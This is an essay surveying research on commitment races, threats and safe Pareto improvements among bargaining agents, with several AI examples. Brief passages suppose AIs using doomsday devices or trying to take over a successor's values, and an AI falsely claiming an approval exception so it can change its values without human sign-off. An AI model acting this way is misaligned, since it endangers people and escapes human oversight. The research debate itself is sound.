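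In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that having any means of revoking a commitment loses value against a rational opponent, and that a driver who doubts her own model should adjust her probabilities beforehand. The reply was that she should reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, but that this doesn't tell her what to do once she thinks of one.

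Kokotajlo asked what the proposal gains, since a threatener could act crazy on purpose, and a victim that became aware of such threateners would revise its prior and give in. The reply from the paper's side was that a victim that had known about them from the start would also have wanted to give in. Others can benefit only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know, so it has no reason to be afraid of thinking.

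That answer seems too quick, because a threatener chooses which possibilities to bring up. She will mention crazy threateners but not the people watching to see whether the victim gives in. How much she can gain this way depends on how the agent sets its new prior, which the paper leaves open. An agent that gave equal weight to every possibility it knew of, a method that Macé and colleagues call unrealistic, would go from ignoring crazy predictors to giving them a probability of one half merely because somebody mentioned them. An agent that estimated how often evolution would produce them might settle on 1 percent and drive on. Open-mindedness is safest when the other side has little influence over that estimate.

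Kokotajlo worried more that the problem returns for logical facts, which agents learn by calculation rather than observation. Suppose the driver has a copy of the predictor's program and works out that the predictor will drive on. Because she hasn't observed anything, she may treat this as something her prior should have contained all along, and give way. Other agents would then have a reason to make sure that anyone who thinks hard about them finds that they drive on. He also doubted that observation and calculation provide distinct kinds of evidence. The reply was that nobody knows how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before working them out, which is a problem for any decision theory that needs such probabilities. Kokotajlo still found it plausible that being updateless about observations alone would help somewhat.

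A commenter on Soto's post was content for agents to update freely on their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, though it loses out in some situations. Soto replied that he would accept this too if he were sure that none of the other agents would exploit each other's reasoning, but he didn't think that very likely.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT) on different grounds. He imagines an agent that starts out thinking it equally likely to end up on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward agents for updating. If the reward is large enough, the agent will behave on Earth as the lizards would like, however much evidence it sees that it is on Earth. An agent that starts with a wide range of possibilities will probably include some like this. Demski also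 imagines designers who know that one of two priors describes human beliefs but can't tell which. If acting on a mixture of the two would lead their AI to catastrophe, they would want it to find out which was right. He thinks we are in the same position with our own priors.

He considers, but does not fully endorse, a requirement that an agent eventually update on every fact. This would get rid of the lizards. But an agent facing a permanently committed threatener would eventually treat the threat as a fact and give in, so its refusals would deter only threateners less patient than itself.

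### A delay before commitments bind

Another approach is to make every commitment provisional for a while. The forum post *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* describes a shared registry that records when each agent publishes a commitment. The registry could be a blockchain or a powerful international body.

1. An agent publishes a commitment, which doesn't bind it until a fixed period has passed.
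2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep the commitment or withdraw it. It sends the registry this decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read yet.
3. After the period ends, the agent reveals its decision, and the registry enforces it if it matches the scrambled version.
4. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's, but only if the other agent's period ends first.

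Suppose Alice and Bob are three minutes from a crash in which each would lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The delay is one minute. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to drive on. Bob, who hasn't seen it yet, does the same a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would now be certain to crash. Here both find out that Alice was first, and only Bob can make his decision depend on hers. He decides to withdraw his commitment if she doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves.

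The decisions have to stay secret until the period ends. Otherwise, Alice would try to prove early that she would never withdraw, and agents would race to do that instead. To prevent this, anyone who learns a decision before the period ends can cancel the commitment. Another rule lets Bob offer Alice a better deal and lets her make her decision depend on whether he keeps to it. In the post's example, both stop, Bob publicly declares Alice the tougher driver, and he pays her 1. She ends up with 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

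In a simple game like Chicken, Bob could do almost as well without a registry by committing to drive on unless he turns out to have committed second. But he would have to know in advance every commitment that could clash with his own. The registry's delay gives agents time to discover clashes they didn't foresee, such as the one between Kokotajlo's two AIs with different definitions of bullying. The delay has to be longer than the time agents need to find and understand each other's commitments.

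The protocol doesn't end the race, because whoever publishes first still wins. It is meant to confine the race to the moment of publication and to make losing it much less harmful than a crash. A commenter objected that a first mover would rather bind herself irrevocably by some other means. Another replied that Alice loses nothing by using the protocol, since her commitment becomes final before Bob's and he then does best to withdraw.

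That reply holds only if Bob has no other way to commit either. Suppose he sees Alice's provisional commitment after ten seconds and throws a real steering wheel out of the window. Alice can still withdraw, and she would rather lose 20 than 100. The delay has given Bob most of a minute to bind himself before she does, so she has a reason to throw out her own wheel at the start. The protocol itself doesn't prevent this. The post's author conceded that other ways of committing may be too easy, and that making the registry so much easier to use and more credible would take a "crazy amount of cooperation". The post suggests starting with a handful of the most important players, penalising commitments made elsewhere, and doing both before anyone has an advantage to protect.

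An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it, or it could refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol therefore works only if the opponent can't credibly bind himself elsewhere and cares more about avoiding this crash than about his reputation in the next game. An AI that can rewrite its own code, and prove that it has, doesn't meet the first condition.

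### Putting off knowledge of the other side

An agent that can't control how others commit may still be able to control what it learns about them. Kokotajlo advises such an agent to put off thinking about what adversaries might commit to. He suggests the agent bind itself to this one precaution until it has found a bargaining policy with good properties. He hopes this will mostly be enough if agents do it before they stumble on too much information about each other.

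This advice works only if an agent can study bargaining without learning much about the bargainers it will face. Soto points out that even basic game theory contains some of that information, but he thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. The advice protects the agent from threateners who commit because they expect it to think about them and yield, but not from an Alice who would have committed anyway.

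*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), turns this into a fixed order of steps for agents so far apart that they know each other only through simulation. The author argued that such an agent is under no real time pressure, because nobody else's commitment can affect it until it runs the simulation. It can think for as long as it likes, commit to a demand and to refusing threats, and only then simulate the other side. The only other limit is that it must not think for so long that simulating it takes more computation than others can manage.

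Both sides then commit blind, so their demands may overlap, and the post adds a graduated punishment to limit the damage. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Without the extra punishment, a side that demanded 70 would get 70 from anyone who asked for only 30 and would otherwise still keep 49, so it would risk nothing by demanding 70. If both sides apply the full rule, a side that demands 70 against a demand of 51 ends up with 28.

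On 13 April, the author became less sure that agents could finish thinking about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. Three days later, the author reported a worse flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who had turned into "a rock with an ultimatum" before learning of the exception. The exception wouldn't lead anyone to become a rock, since it excludes anyone who knew about it, and it would spare the agent from fighting those who had become rocks anyway. But if agents have good reason to add the exception, becoming a rock without looking is a winning move again, so the race may come back.

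A commenter thought that agents should refuse even then, because the refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If greedy agents often hide behind rocks, others will come to suspect all rocks. The author granted that this might be the better explanation of why races would end fairly, but became less certain that they would. For refusal to work in this way, the prospect of it must somehow influence even agents that can't simulate the refuser. The author suggested that this might be possible if a complex agent decides using simple methods that those agents can imagine.

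The author still defends the graduated punishment as a way to prevent a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. This is reasonable for small overlaps, but the rule destroys three times the overlap. If two sides each demand 51 of 100 units, they lose 6 in total, and if each demands 60, they lose 60. Kokotajlo's two AIs, claiming 67 and 50, would keep 33 and 16, losing about half of the total, compared with a quarter or a third under the acceptance rule and everything in a war. The punishment therefore works well only if the other side uses the same rule and independently arrives at a demand that is nearly compatible.

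## The view that agents should make failed bargaining less costly

The graduated punishment changes what agents want to demand, since a side that demands more ends up with less. Other proposals try to leave every demand as it was and change only what happens when demands clash. Suppose two countries, A and B, would go to war over a territory worth 100. A would have a 70% chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth 30, so fighting gives A 40 on average and B nothing. They could instead hold a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of getting the territory and B a 30% chance, which is worth 70 to A and 30 to B on average. Both do better than by fighting, and they don't have to agree on a fair division.

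### How softer conflict can backfire

Agents may demand more when they have less to lose from conflict. In the lock-in game with a demand for 60, a clash left both agents with nothing, and each locked in one time in five. If each agent instead keeps 30 after a clash, locking in is less risky, and the stable probability of locking in rises to one half.

| | Each locks in with probability | Conflict | Each expects |
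|---|---|---|---|
| A clash leaves each with 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| A clash leaves each with 30, and they take this into account | 0.5 | 25% | 45 |
| A clash leaves each with 30, but they bargain as if it left them with 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 49.2 |

Making a clash less harmful leaves both agents worse off if they bargain differently because of it. If a clash left each agent with 40, the same as giving way, both would always lock in. They benefit only if they keep bargaining as though a clash would leave them with nothing, so each proposal needs a way to ensure that they do.

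### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and, in the usual strict sense, makes someone better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call one safe if the improvement is certain however the players would have resolved the original game, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome was.

Their example has two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send an army. A country with an army can invade one without, in which case the invader gains 5 and the victim loses 5, so both delegates send armies. If both then make a demand, they fight. The countries could instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war.

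| Delegates' choices | With armies | Without armies | What the delegates are told to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' payoffs are the same as before, so they should demand and refrain as they would have with armies. But when both demand, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3. If each delegate demands one time in four, which is the game's only stable outcome that treats them alike, a country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

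The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that has a lower payoff than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other.

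Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions very weak. The assumption about structure seems easier to doubt, because people often settle games like Chicken using things that aren't in the payoffs, such as custom or who arrived first. A human delegate who knows that nobody will die may also be bolder, regardless of his contract's terms for a clash. The assumption is more plausible for programs built to act only on the payoffs, especially if the other side can read the programs.

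*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to anyone who chooses which game others will play, such as a designer comparing two sets of rules. If every outcome under one set is better than the corresponding outcome under the other, the designer can choose without predicting how people will play under either.

### Playing Chicken with tokens

The desert agreement requires each country to trust that the other's delegate will treat a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, replace this trust with promises that outsiders can check afterwards. The players write their moves on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and then do whatever they agreed beforehand for that combination of moves. They call this a token game, because the moves on paper mean nothing apart from the agreement.

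Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players pay each other as well. Their example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra move, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing, whatever the first driver does. Swerving always gives the second driver more than conceding, so on his own he would never concede. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other pair of moves produces more than 6, so the drivers have more to share if he concedes.

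| Moves on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the drivers actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 |

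Each payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which halves every difference between payoffs. Swerving against a driver who dares now gains 5 instead of 10, and daring against a driver who swerves now gains 1 instead of 2. In both games, daring is the better choice if the other driver dares less than one time in six, so a driver has no reason to play the token game differently. The drivers now reach a version of the same outcome they would have reached before, and it is at least as good for both.

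The token game works even if the drivers disagree about what would have happened. If each is sure that the other will swerve, each expects 5, and no fixed deal can satisfy both because they can share at most 8. The token game still gives 5 to a driver who dares while the other swerves, so a confident driver loses nothing by accepting it, and gains if he has misjudged his opponent.

The crash has to stay bad for both drivers for the same reason. If daring at the same time gave them 4 each, both would always write "dare", and the token game would amount to a deal for 4 each. A driver who expected to win 5 would refuse that deal. So the drivers still have to crash for real some of the time, or lose as much in some other way.

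The drivers can also disagree about which token game to play. If the first driver's payoffs all rose by 2 and the second driver's stayed the same, the four outcomes would be (−7, −9), (7, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 3). The drivers can produce these too, and none is worse for either driver than the original outcome. A first driver who expects to win prefers this version because it gives him 7 instead of 5, and the second driver prefers its mirror image. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It partly recreates the dispute that the agreement was supposed to avoid, although both drivers would still rather accept either version than have none.

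Some games allow no token game. In Slantchev's version of Chicken, every outcome except the crash gives the drivers a total of 0, so from any of those outcomes neither can gain without the other losing. The payoffs of 1 and −1 therefore can't change. A rule that multiplies payoffs by one number and adds another can't leave both unchanged and still raise the crash payoff of −5, even if the drivers can pay each other.

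Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper gets around this with an outside bettor, and shows that some such arrangement exists in almost every game whose total payoff can vary. In Slantchev's game, the drivers could agree that if both choose to dare, they will both swerve instead and pay the bettor 5 each. Each still loses 5 when both choose to dare, so they choose as before, but they never crash. When each driver dares one time in five, both dare 4 percent of the time, so the bettor collects 0.4 on average. If the bettor pays the drivers 0.2 each in advance, each driver's average rises from −0.2 to 0. The bettor would need to be sure that the drivers won't secretly agree never to dare together.

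Changing what a delegate cares about can do more. The desert agreement removes all the damage of a war, even though the peaceful outcomes of that game also have a fixed total. It depends on others verifying the delegate's new goals, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld think is infeasible when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions themselves. Verification might be feasible for agents whose policies can be read.

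### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts, with no other reason to care about it, in the hope that threats will target it instead of the agent's original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar. Researchers have since tried giving such goals to language models.

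The extortionist Alice demands 40 when she has to guess her victims' thresholds. Four in ten refuse, and she does 100 of harm to each of them at a cost of 20 to herself. Now suppose that each victim adopts the goal of keeping a worthless block of stone intact, and puts the block in a vault that would cost Alice 19 to break into.

Each victim has to pay to save the stone exactly as often as it would pay to avoid the real harm. A victim with a threshold of 30 pays up to 30 for the stone, and one with a threshold of 70 pays up to 70. Alice then prefers to threaten the stone, because she receives the same payments and loses 1 less whenever a victim refuses. If victims' thresholds for the stone were a tenth lower, she would expect only 14 from threatening it and 16 from the original threat, so she would go back to the original threat.

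| | Original threat | Stone costs Alice 19 | Stone costs Alice nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her demand | 40 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Victims who refuse | 40% | 40.5% | 50% |
| Her average gain | 16 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Average payment per victim | 24 | 24.1 | 25 |
| Average real harm per victim | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With the vault, victims refuse about as often as before, but Alice destroys a stone that was worth nothing to them until they adopted the goal. Her demand rises by only half a unit because carrying out the new threat costs her almost as much as the old one. Still, a victim with a threshold of 70 now pays 40.5 instead of 40, so it is slightly worse off than if no one had adopted a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes surrogate goals as an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

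If destroying the stone costs Alice nothing, she demands 50. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by treating the threat as a bargaining problem. Under Nash's solution, the payment is half the difference between the victim's loss and the threatener's cost, multiplied by the threat's credibility, a number between 0 and 1. For a fully credible threat, this gives 40, 40.5 and 50, the same demands as in the table. A surrogate that costs less to attack than the real goal therefore weakens the victim's bargaining position.

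A victim has to make its surrogate goal just slightly easier to attack than its real goal, which is difficult if it doesn't know how hard each attack would be for the threatener. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as one of two main obstacles. The threatener also takes a risk, because the victim might not really care about the surrogate goal. The victim can compensate the threatener by making the surrogate goal a little easier still to attack, but this leads to slightly higher demands.

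An agent that really cared about the stone might also waste resources guarding it when nobody was making threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the agent only needs a policy of conceding to threats against the surrogate as often as it would to equally credible threats against its real goals, without changing its preferences in general.

Surrogate goals don't stop extortion. If Alice can read her victims' thresholds, she can demand no more than each will accept, so nobody refuses and the stone stays in its vault. The victims lose as much as they would without the stone. It helps only when a threatener misjudges a threshold or committed herself before reading it.

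### Programs that renegotiate

A surrogate goal requires only one agent to change how it bargains, though the threatener still has to notice the goal and target it instead. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study what agents can do if both add a rule for improving on bad outcomes to programs that can read each other. Each program also contains a default, which is how its owner would have bargained anyway.

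1. It checks whether the other program also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. It applies its own rule to find an outcome that both would like at least as much, and checks whether the other program's rule gives the same one.
4. If the two match, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would do against the other's default.

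The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent of the say over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If each keeps its demand but adds a clause proposing that both try to take over without doomsday devices if negotiation fails, they get a struggle instead of a catastrophe.

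The programs have to propose the same improvement, so the selection problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. The programs also have to agree on that rule, but the paper shows that they could reach the same outcomes with any such rule by adjusting their sets, so neither side has a reason to fight over it.

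Suppose two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. This happens when each assistant insists on its own favourite. If either gave way completely to the other, its owner would still get 1.

Each assistant now adds to its set every outcome that gives the other side exactly 1 and its own side at least 1. The sets overlap at 1 each, so the assistants meet in the third slot. In general, each side gets at least its floor, which is the least it gets in any outcome that can't be improved for both sides at once. Neither side does worse than if it had conceded fully to the other's demands.

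An assistant can safely offer the floor because the other side can't exploit that offer. Suppose the first assistant also offered a coin toss between the first two slots, which is worth 2 to each owner. A second assistant that would have accepted the first slot and got 1 could now refuse it and get 2, leaving the first assistant with 2 instead of 3. Because of this risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues can't guarantee more than the floor, and they show that agents with some plausible beliefs won't do better than it. Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure for programs with different ideas of fairness reaches the same floor, but he didn't show that each program would choose to follow it out of self-interest.

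The floor is worth more when conflict would be worse. If each side would lose 50 units in a war over 100 and win nothing, the floor is 0 each, so the renegotiation clause saves them the losses of the war but gets them none of the 100 units. Kokotajlo's two AIs claim 67 and 50. A's floor is 50, since B can use only half of the computing power, and B's floor is 0. The acceptance rule would leave them with more in total, either 50 for A and 25 for B or 33 each. Renegotiation is most useful against the worst outcomes, such as mutual destruction, which both sides would give up everything at stake to avoid.

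Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, list the conditions for the result. Agents must commit independently, everyone must know that every commitment is credible, and no one may expect others to bargain harder in response to the clause. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume in their proof that each side knows the other's payoffs, but expect that they can relax this.

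The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three worked on the paper, has since found that the second algorithm needs reworking. It offers the floor unconditionally, so another program has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the floor only to programs that don't do this seems likely to fix the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally.

### Whether the other side will agree

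Every version of the proposal is meant to leave both sides at least as well off as they would have been with their original demands. But without the proposal, they might have made different demands. An agent that expects failed bargaining to do less harm may choose a tougher default demand, and a counterpart that suspects this has a reason to stay out of the agreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate tests for whether a counterpart can safely join. An agent's demands are participation-independent if they would have been the same had this counterpart not joined. They are foreknowledge-independent if they would have been the same had the agent known, before choosing them, that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known this counterpart would stay out, passes the participation test and fails the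 foreknowledge test.

The difference matters to a victim that follows the acceptance rule. Such a victim pays Alice's demand for 40 just under one time in three, which deters her only because a refused threat costs her 20. Suppose she learns that her victims have adopted a clause under which a refused threat costs neither side anything. If they keep paying as often, the same threat earns her about 13 on average, so she starts making it. Once she has bound herself to the threat, she would demand 40 of a victim without the clause too, so she meets the participation test. But she would never have made the threat if she had known that victims wouldn't use the clause, and the clause leaves them worse off.

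Participation independence is simpler to argue for, since it means that joining never leaves a counterpart in a worse bargaining position than refusing. It holds automatically in the model used by DiGiovanni and colleagues, because agents choose their programs independently. Foreknowledge independence seems closer to what a victim like Alice's would want, and it ensures that an AI that prepares for these agreements doesn't become more dangerous to others that never use them. It is harder to satisfy, because expecting an agreement could influence many decisions made years earlier, including how developers train their AIs.

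A counterpart might also refuse to join such an agreement and then bargain harder against agents that do join. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents don't expect this. If A offers a fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against it, a B that bargains harder loses the fallback that gave it a reason to. But this works only if B bases its demands on detailed information about A. As Soto pointed out, an agent that responds to detailed information lets others steer it, so B might look only at whether A uses such agreements. If B thinks agents that use them are generally soft, it may demand more from all of them.

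Oesterheld has identified another gap in the case for his own proposal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises. The desert agreement is a safe improvement, so it is guaranteed to be better for both countries than telling their delegates to play the original game, but not better than everything else either country could do. If A believes that B's delegate will yield to a firm enough demand, A might do better to order its army into the desert and allow its delegate no discretion.

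One response is to look for a change that improves on any program an agent might have chosen. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this, but their approach depends on assumptions about beliefs. Oesterheld also considers having an agent decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal before considering other commitments. In that order, adopting the goal is an improvement whatever the agent goes on to choose.

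### Why the race continues

This approach does not end the commitment race. It is designed to leave demands unchanged, so an agent that would have gained by locking in a demand of 60 before others could read its policy still gains by doing so. Agents that bargain as before clash just as often but lose less when they do.

Renegotiation also works only if both agents add the clause before their commitments become final. An agent that hurriedly rewrites itself to fight anyone who demands more than what it considers a fair share, with no exceptions, can't renegotiate later. Adding the clause early has little downside for an agent if its counterparts meet the conditions, so an AI that feels it has to commit quickly could include it without slowing down. This is an advantage over proposals that require an agent to wait, because waiting exposes it to agents that commit first.

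Surrogate goals may be more sensitive to timing. Suppose an agent sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal. Threats provoked by those demands will target something the agent doesn't care about, so it has little reason to be moderate. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it will care about that target when it chooses its demands. An agent that has already made its bargaining commitments may therefore have missed its chance to persuade others that the surrogate goal hasn't made it greedier.

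The theory is also weakest where one agent commits before the other, as happens in many races. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents commit simultaneously. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that in unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but it hasn't checked the details. An agent that moves first might use its announcement to influence what others commit to. If getting others to join is harder once someone has moved, agents that are slow to adopt the clause could lose the option.

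The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test current models for commitments that would rule such agreements out, and worries that people could also rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any human. Developers would have to write that exception in advance, and an AI with other reasons to change its values would have an incentive to claim that it applied.

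## Whether refusing threats works only if the refusal is seen

Safe Pareto improvements make clashes less destructive, but they leave Alice with as much reason to threaten people as before. A victim who refuses to pay is trying to remove that reason. He succeeds if Alice learns of his refusal before she commits and lets it change what she does.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which refusing threats fails because the threatener forgets about the refusal. Two people share a desert island, and each can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One of them has a bomb that could blow up the island and always carries out his threats, so he forces the other to work for him by threatening to explode it. She escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. He can see that threatening her would now only get them both killed, so he stops. One day he forgets that she has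 changed, and threatens to explode the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and they both die.

Parfit thought it was rational for her to change herself but irrational to refuse the coconut, since refusing was certain to be a disaster for her and helped nobody. An updateless agent would refuse anyway, because the same policy had ended her slavery. Parfit also remarked that the bomber had been foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any such change in her. If he had, her change would have made no difference, even if he saw it.

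### How many threateners have to look first

When Alice, an extortionist, harms a victim, he loses 100 and she loses 20. She usually demands 40. The table shows how much a victim loses to her, depending on when she reads his policy.

| What Alice does | Loss to a victim who never pays | Loss to a victim who pays up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy, then decides whether to threaten | 0 | 40 |
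| Binds herself to demand 40, then reads the policy | 100 | 40 |
| Binds herself to demand 40 and never reads it | 100 | 40 |
| Reads the policy first and threatens regardless | 100 | 40 |

Refusing is the better policy only against the Alice in the top row, who reads the victim's policy first and responds to what she reads. If a share *r* of threateners are like her, a victim who never pays loses 100 × (1 − *r*) on average, and one with a threshold of 40 always loses 40. Refusing is therefore better if more than 60 percent of threateners are like her. If 80 percent are, a victim who never pays loses 20 on average, and if half are, the average loss is 50.

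As with Bob's decision about Alice's $1,000, the dividing line depends on how large the demand is compared with the harm, and on what the victim would do instead of refusing. A victim that makes its best response to every demand loses almost 100 to each threatener who reads its policy and 40 to each who doesn't. Refusing is better than this once about 38 percent of threateners read the policy first.

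These figures assume that every victim meets the same number of threateners. Since threateners who can read policies will seek out victims who give in, refusing is probably somewhat better than the figures suggest.

### Refusing when nobody can see it

An extortionist who can't read any individual policy may still know how often people refuse. She could learn this from published figures, from other extortionists or from her own failures. If a share *s* of victims refuse and the rest pay 40, each threat earns her

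40 × (1 − *s*) − 20 × *s*

on average, which is 40 − 60*s*. Threatening people at random stops paying once more than two thirds of them refuse. The acceptance rule uses the same number, but there each victim refuses two times in three, whereas here two victims in three always refuse. If the victims who pay would pay almost 100, she would demand that much, and five in six would have to refuse.

So a victim can be safe even though nobody has looked at his policy, as long as enough others refuse. But his own refusal contributes little to his safety. Among 10,000 victims, one more refusal lowers what Alice expects from a threat by 0.006. If she threatens him, though, refusing costs him 60 more than paying. Every victim is in this position, and if enough of them secretly decide to pay, the refusal rate drops below two thirds and threats become profitable again.

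The temptation to pay while others refuse is small when threats are rare, and disappears when there are none. But suppose one victim in ten meets a threatener who committed herself long ago and makes her threat whatever the victim's policy. If all victims refuse, nobody else threatens them, and they lose an average of 10 each. If they all pay, everyone gets threatened and loses 40. Yet any single victim can cut his average loss from 10 to 4 by paying while the others refuse.

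One remedy is to let outsiders see each refusal, so that each victim benefits from his own. Another is to punish payment, since a fine of more than 60 would make refusing the better choice even for a victim whose policy nobody can see. The problem also shrinks if many victims run the same program. A program that decides for 5,000 of the 10,000 victims raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points if it refuses, so it has good reason to refuse.

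### Threateners who committed before they knew

In Yudkowsky and Samin's view, committing early does a threatener no good against an agent whose policy makes threats unprofitable.

DiGiovanni agrees that such an agent never rewards a threat, but objects that the threatener may have committed before she knew what kind of agent she would face. If she expected most victims to give in, her commitment was a reasonable bet when she made it, and she will carry out the threat even though she now loses by doing so. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to treat her as an obvious idiot.

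With Alice's usual figures, both sides can make reasonable bets and still end up in conflict. Suppose half of all victims refuse, and three threateners in ten have committed themselves without reading any policies. A threatener who cannot read policies gains 10 on average by making a threat. A victim who refuses loses 30 on average, which is less than the 40 he would lose by paying. As a result, 15 percent of encounters end in conflict.

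The threatener may also have chosen not to look at the agent's policy. An agent refuses unfair demands because it would lose bargaining power if it adjusted to whatever others demanded. DiGiovanni points out that a threatener can reason the same way about refusals and commit not to adjust to them.

Whether committing to a threat without reading the victim's policy is profitable depends on how victims respond to a threatener who hasn't read it. Suppose that half of them always pay, three in ten pay only a threatener who committed without reading their policy, and two in ten never pay. If Alice reads first, she gets 40 from each victim who always pays and leaves the others alone, for an average of 20. If she commits without reading, eight in ten pay, for an average of 32, but harming the other two in ten reduces it to 28, so she does better not to read. If the three in ten also refused to pay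 threateners who hadn't read their policy, she would average only 10 by committing without reading.

This is a good argument for never making the exception, and it is close to what Samin says about a stone with "Threat" written on it. But when a victim meets such a threatener, he loses 40 if he makes the exception and 100 if he refuses. Refusing leaves him better off only if his refusal, or that of others who reason as he does, influences threateners before they decide whether to look.

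Kokotajlo first replied to DiGiovanni that an agent is exploited only if the exploiter benefits. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, though others might still harm that agent at a loss to themselves. DiGiovanni accepted this but called it trivially true, since an agent also wants to avoid the harm. Kokotajlo also granted that an agent that looks only at consequences may not find refusing worthwhile if enough of the agents it will meet are already committed. An agent that values justice for its own sake would have a further reason to refuse.

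According to DiGiovanni, a policy of making fair demands and refusing unfair ones solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. He sees no reason to be confident that others will respond, since the agent with the fair policy refuses to respond to them. He also doubts that everyone will adopt it. Intelligent agents tend to agree on how best to solve problems set by nature, but the best way to bargain depends on whom one bargains with. An agent will have learned to make threats if most of its past opponents gave in, or to share if most refused.

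Soto put a similar objection to Yudkowsky. In the Ultimatum game, an opponent could check which split Yudkowsky considers fair and punish him more the further that split is from the opponent's own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's best response would then be to change his mind about what is fair. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't expect capable agents to play in a way that rewards whoever is more sophisticated, and that he would refuse every offer under $9 from an opponent foolish enough to try. Soto answered that the refuser also loses the dollar he could have had, and that he saw no reason to expect most superintelligences to share Yudkowsky's intuition.

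Commitments to be fair have some advantages over commitments to exploit. Two agents committed to refusing threats do each other no harm when they meet, but two committed to making threats may do a great deal. DiGiovanni expects hawkish demands to be uncommon because a wider range of agents will accept an even split, and because evolution tends to favour a liking for symmetrical divisions. He thinks only an agent with very little to lose would risk making such demands, though he doesn't know what AIs with values unlike ours might prefer. Kokotajlo adds that others may join forces in advance against an agent known for threats. He suspects that these advantages favour fairness overall but is far from confident that they solve the problem.

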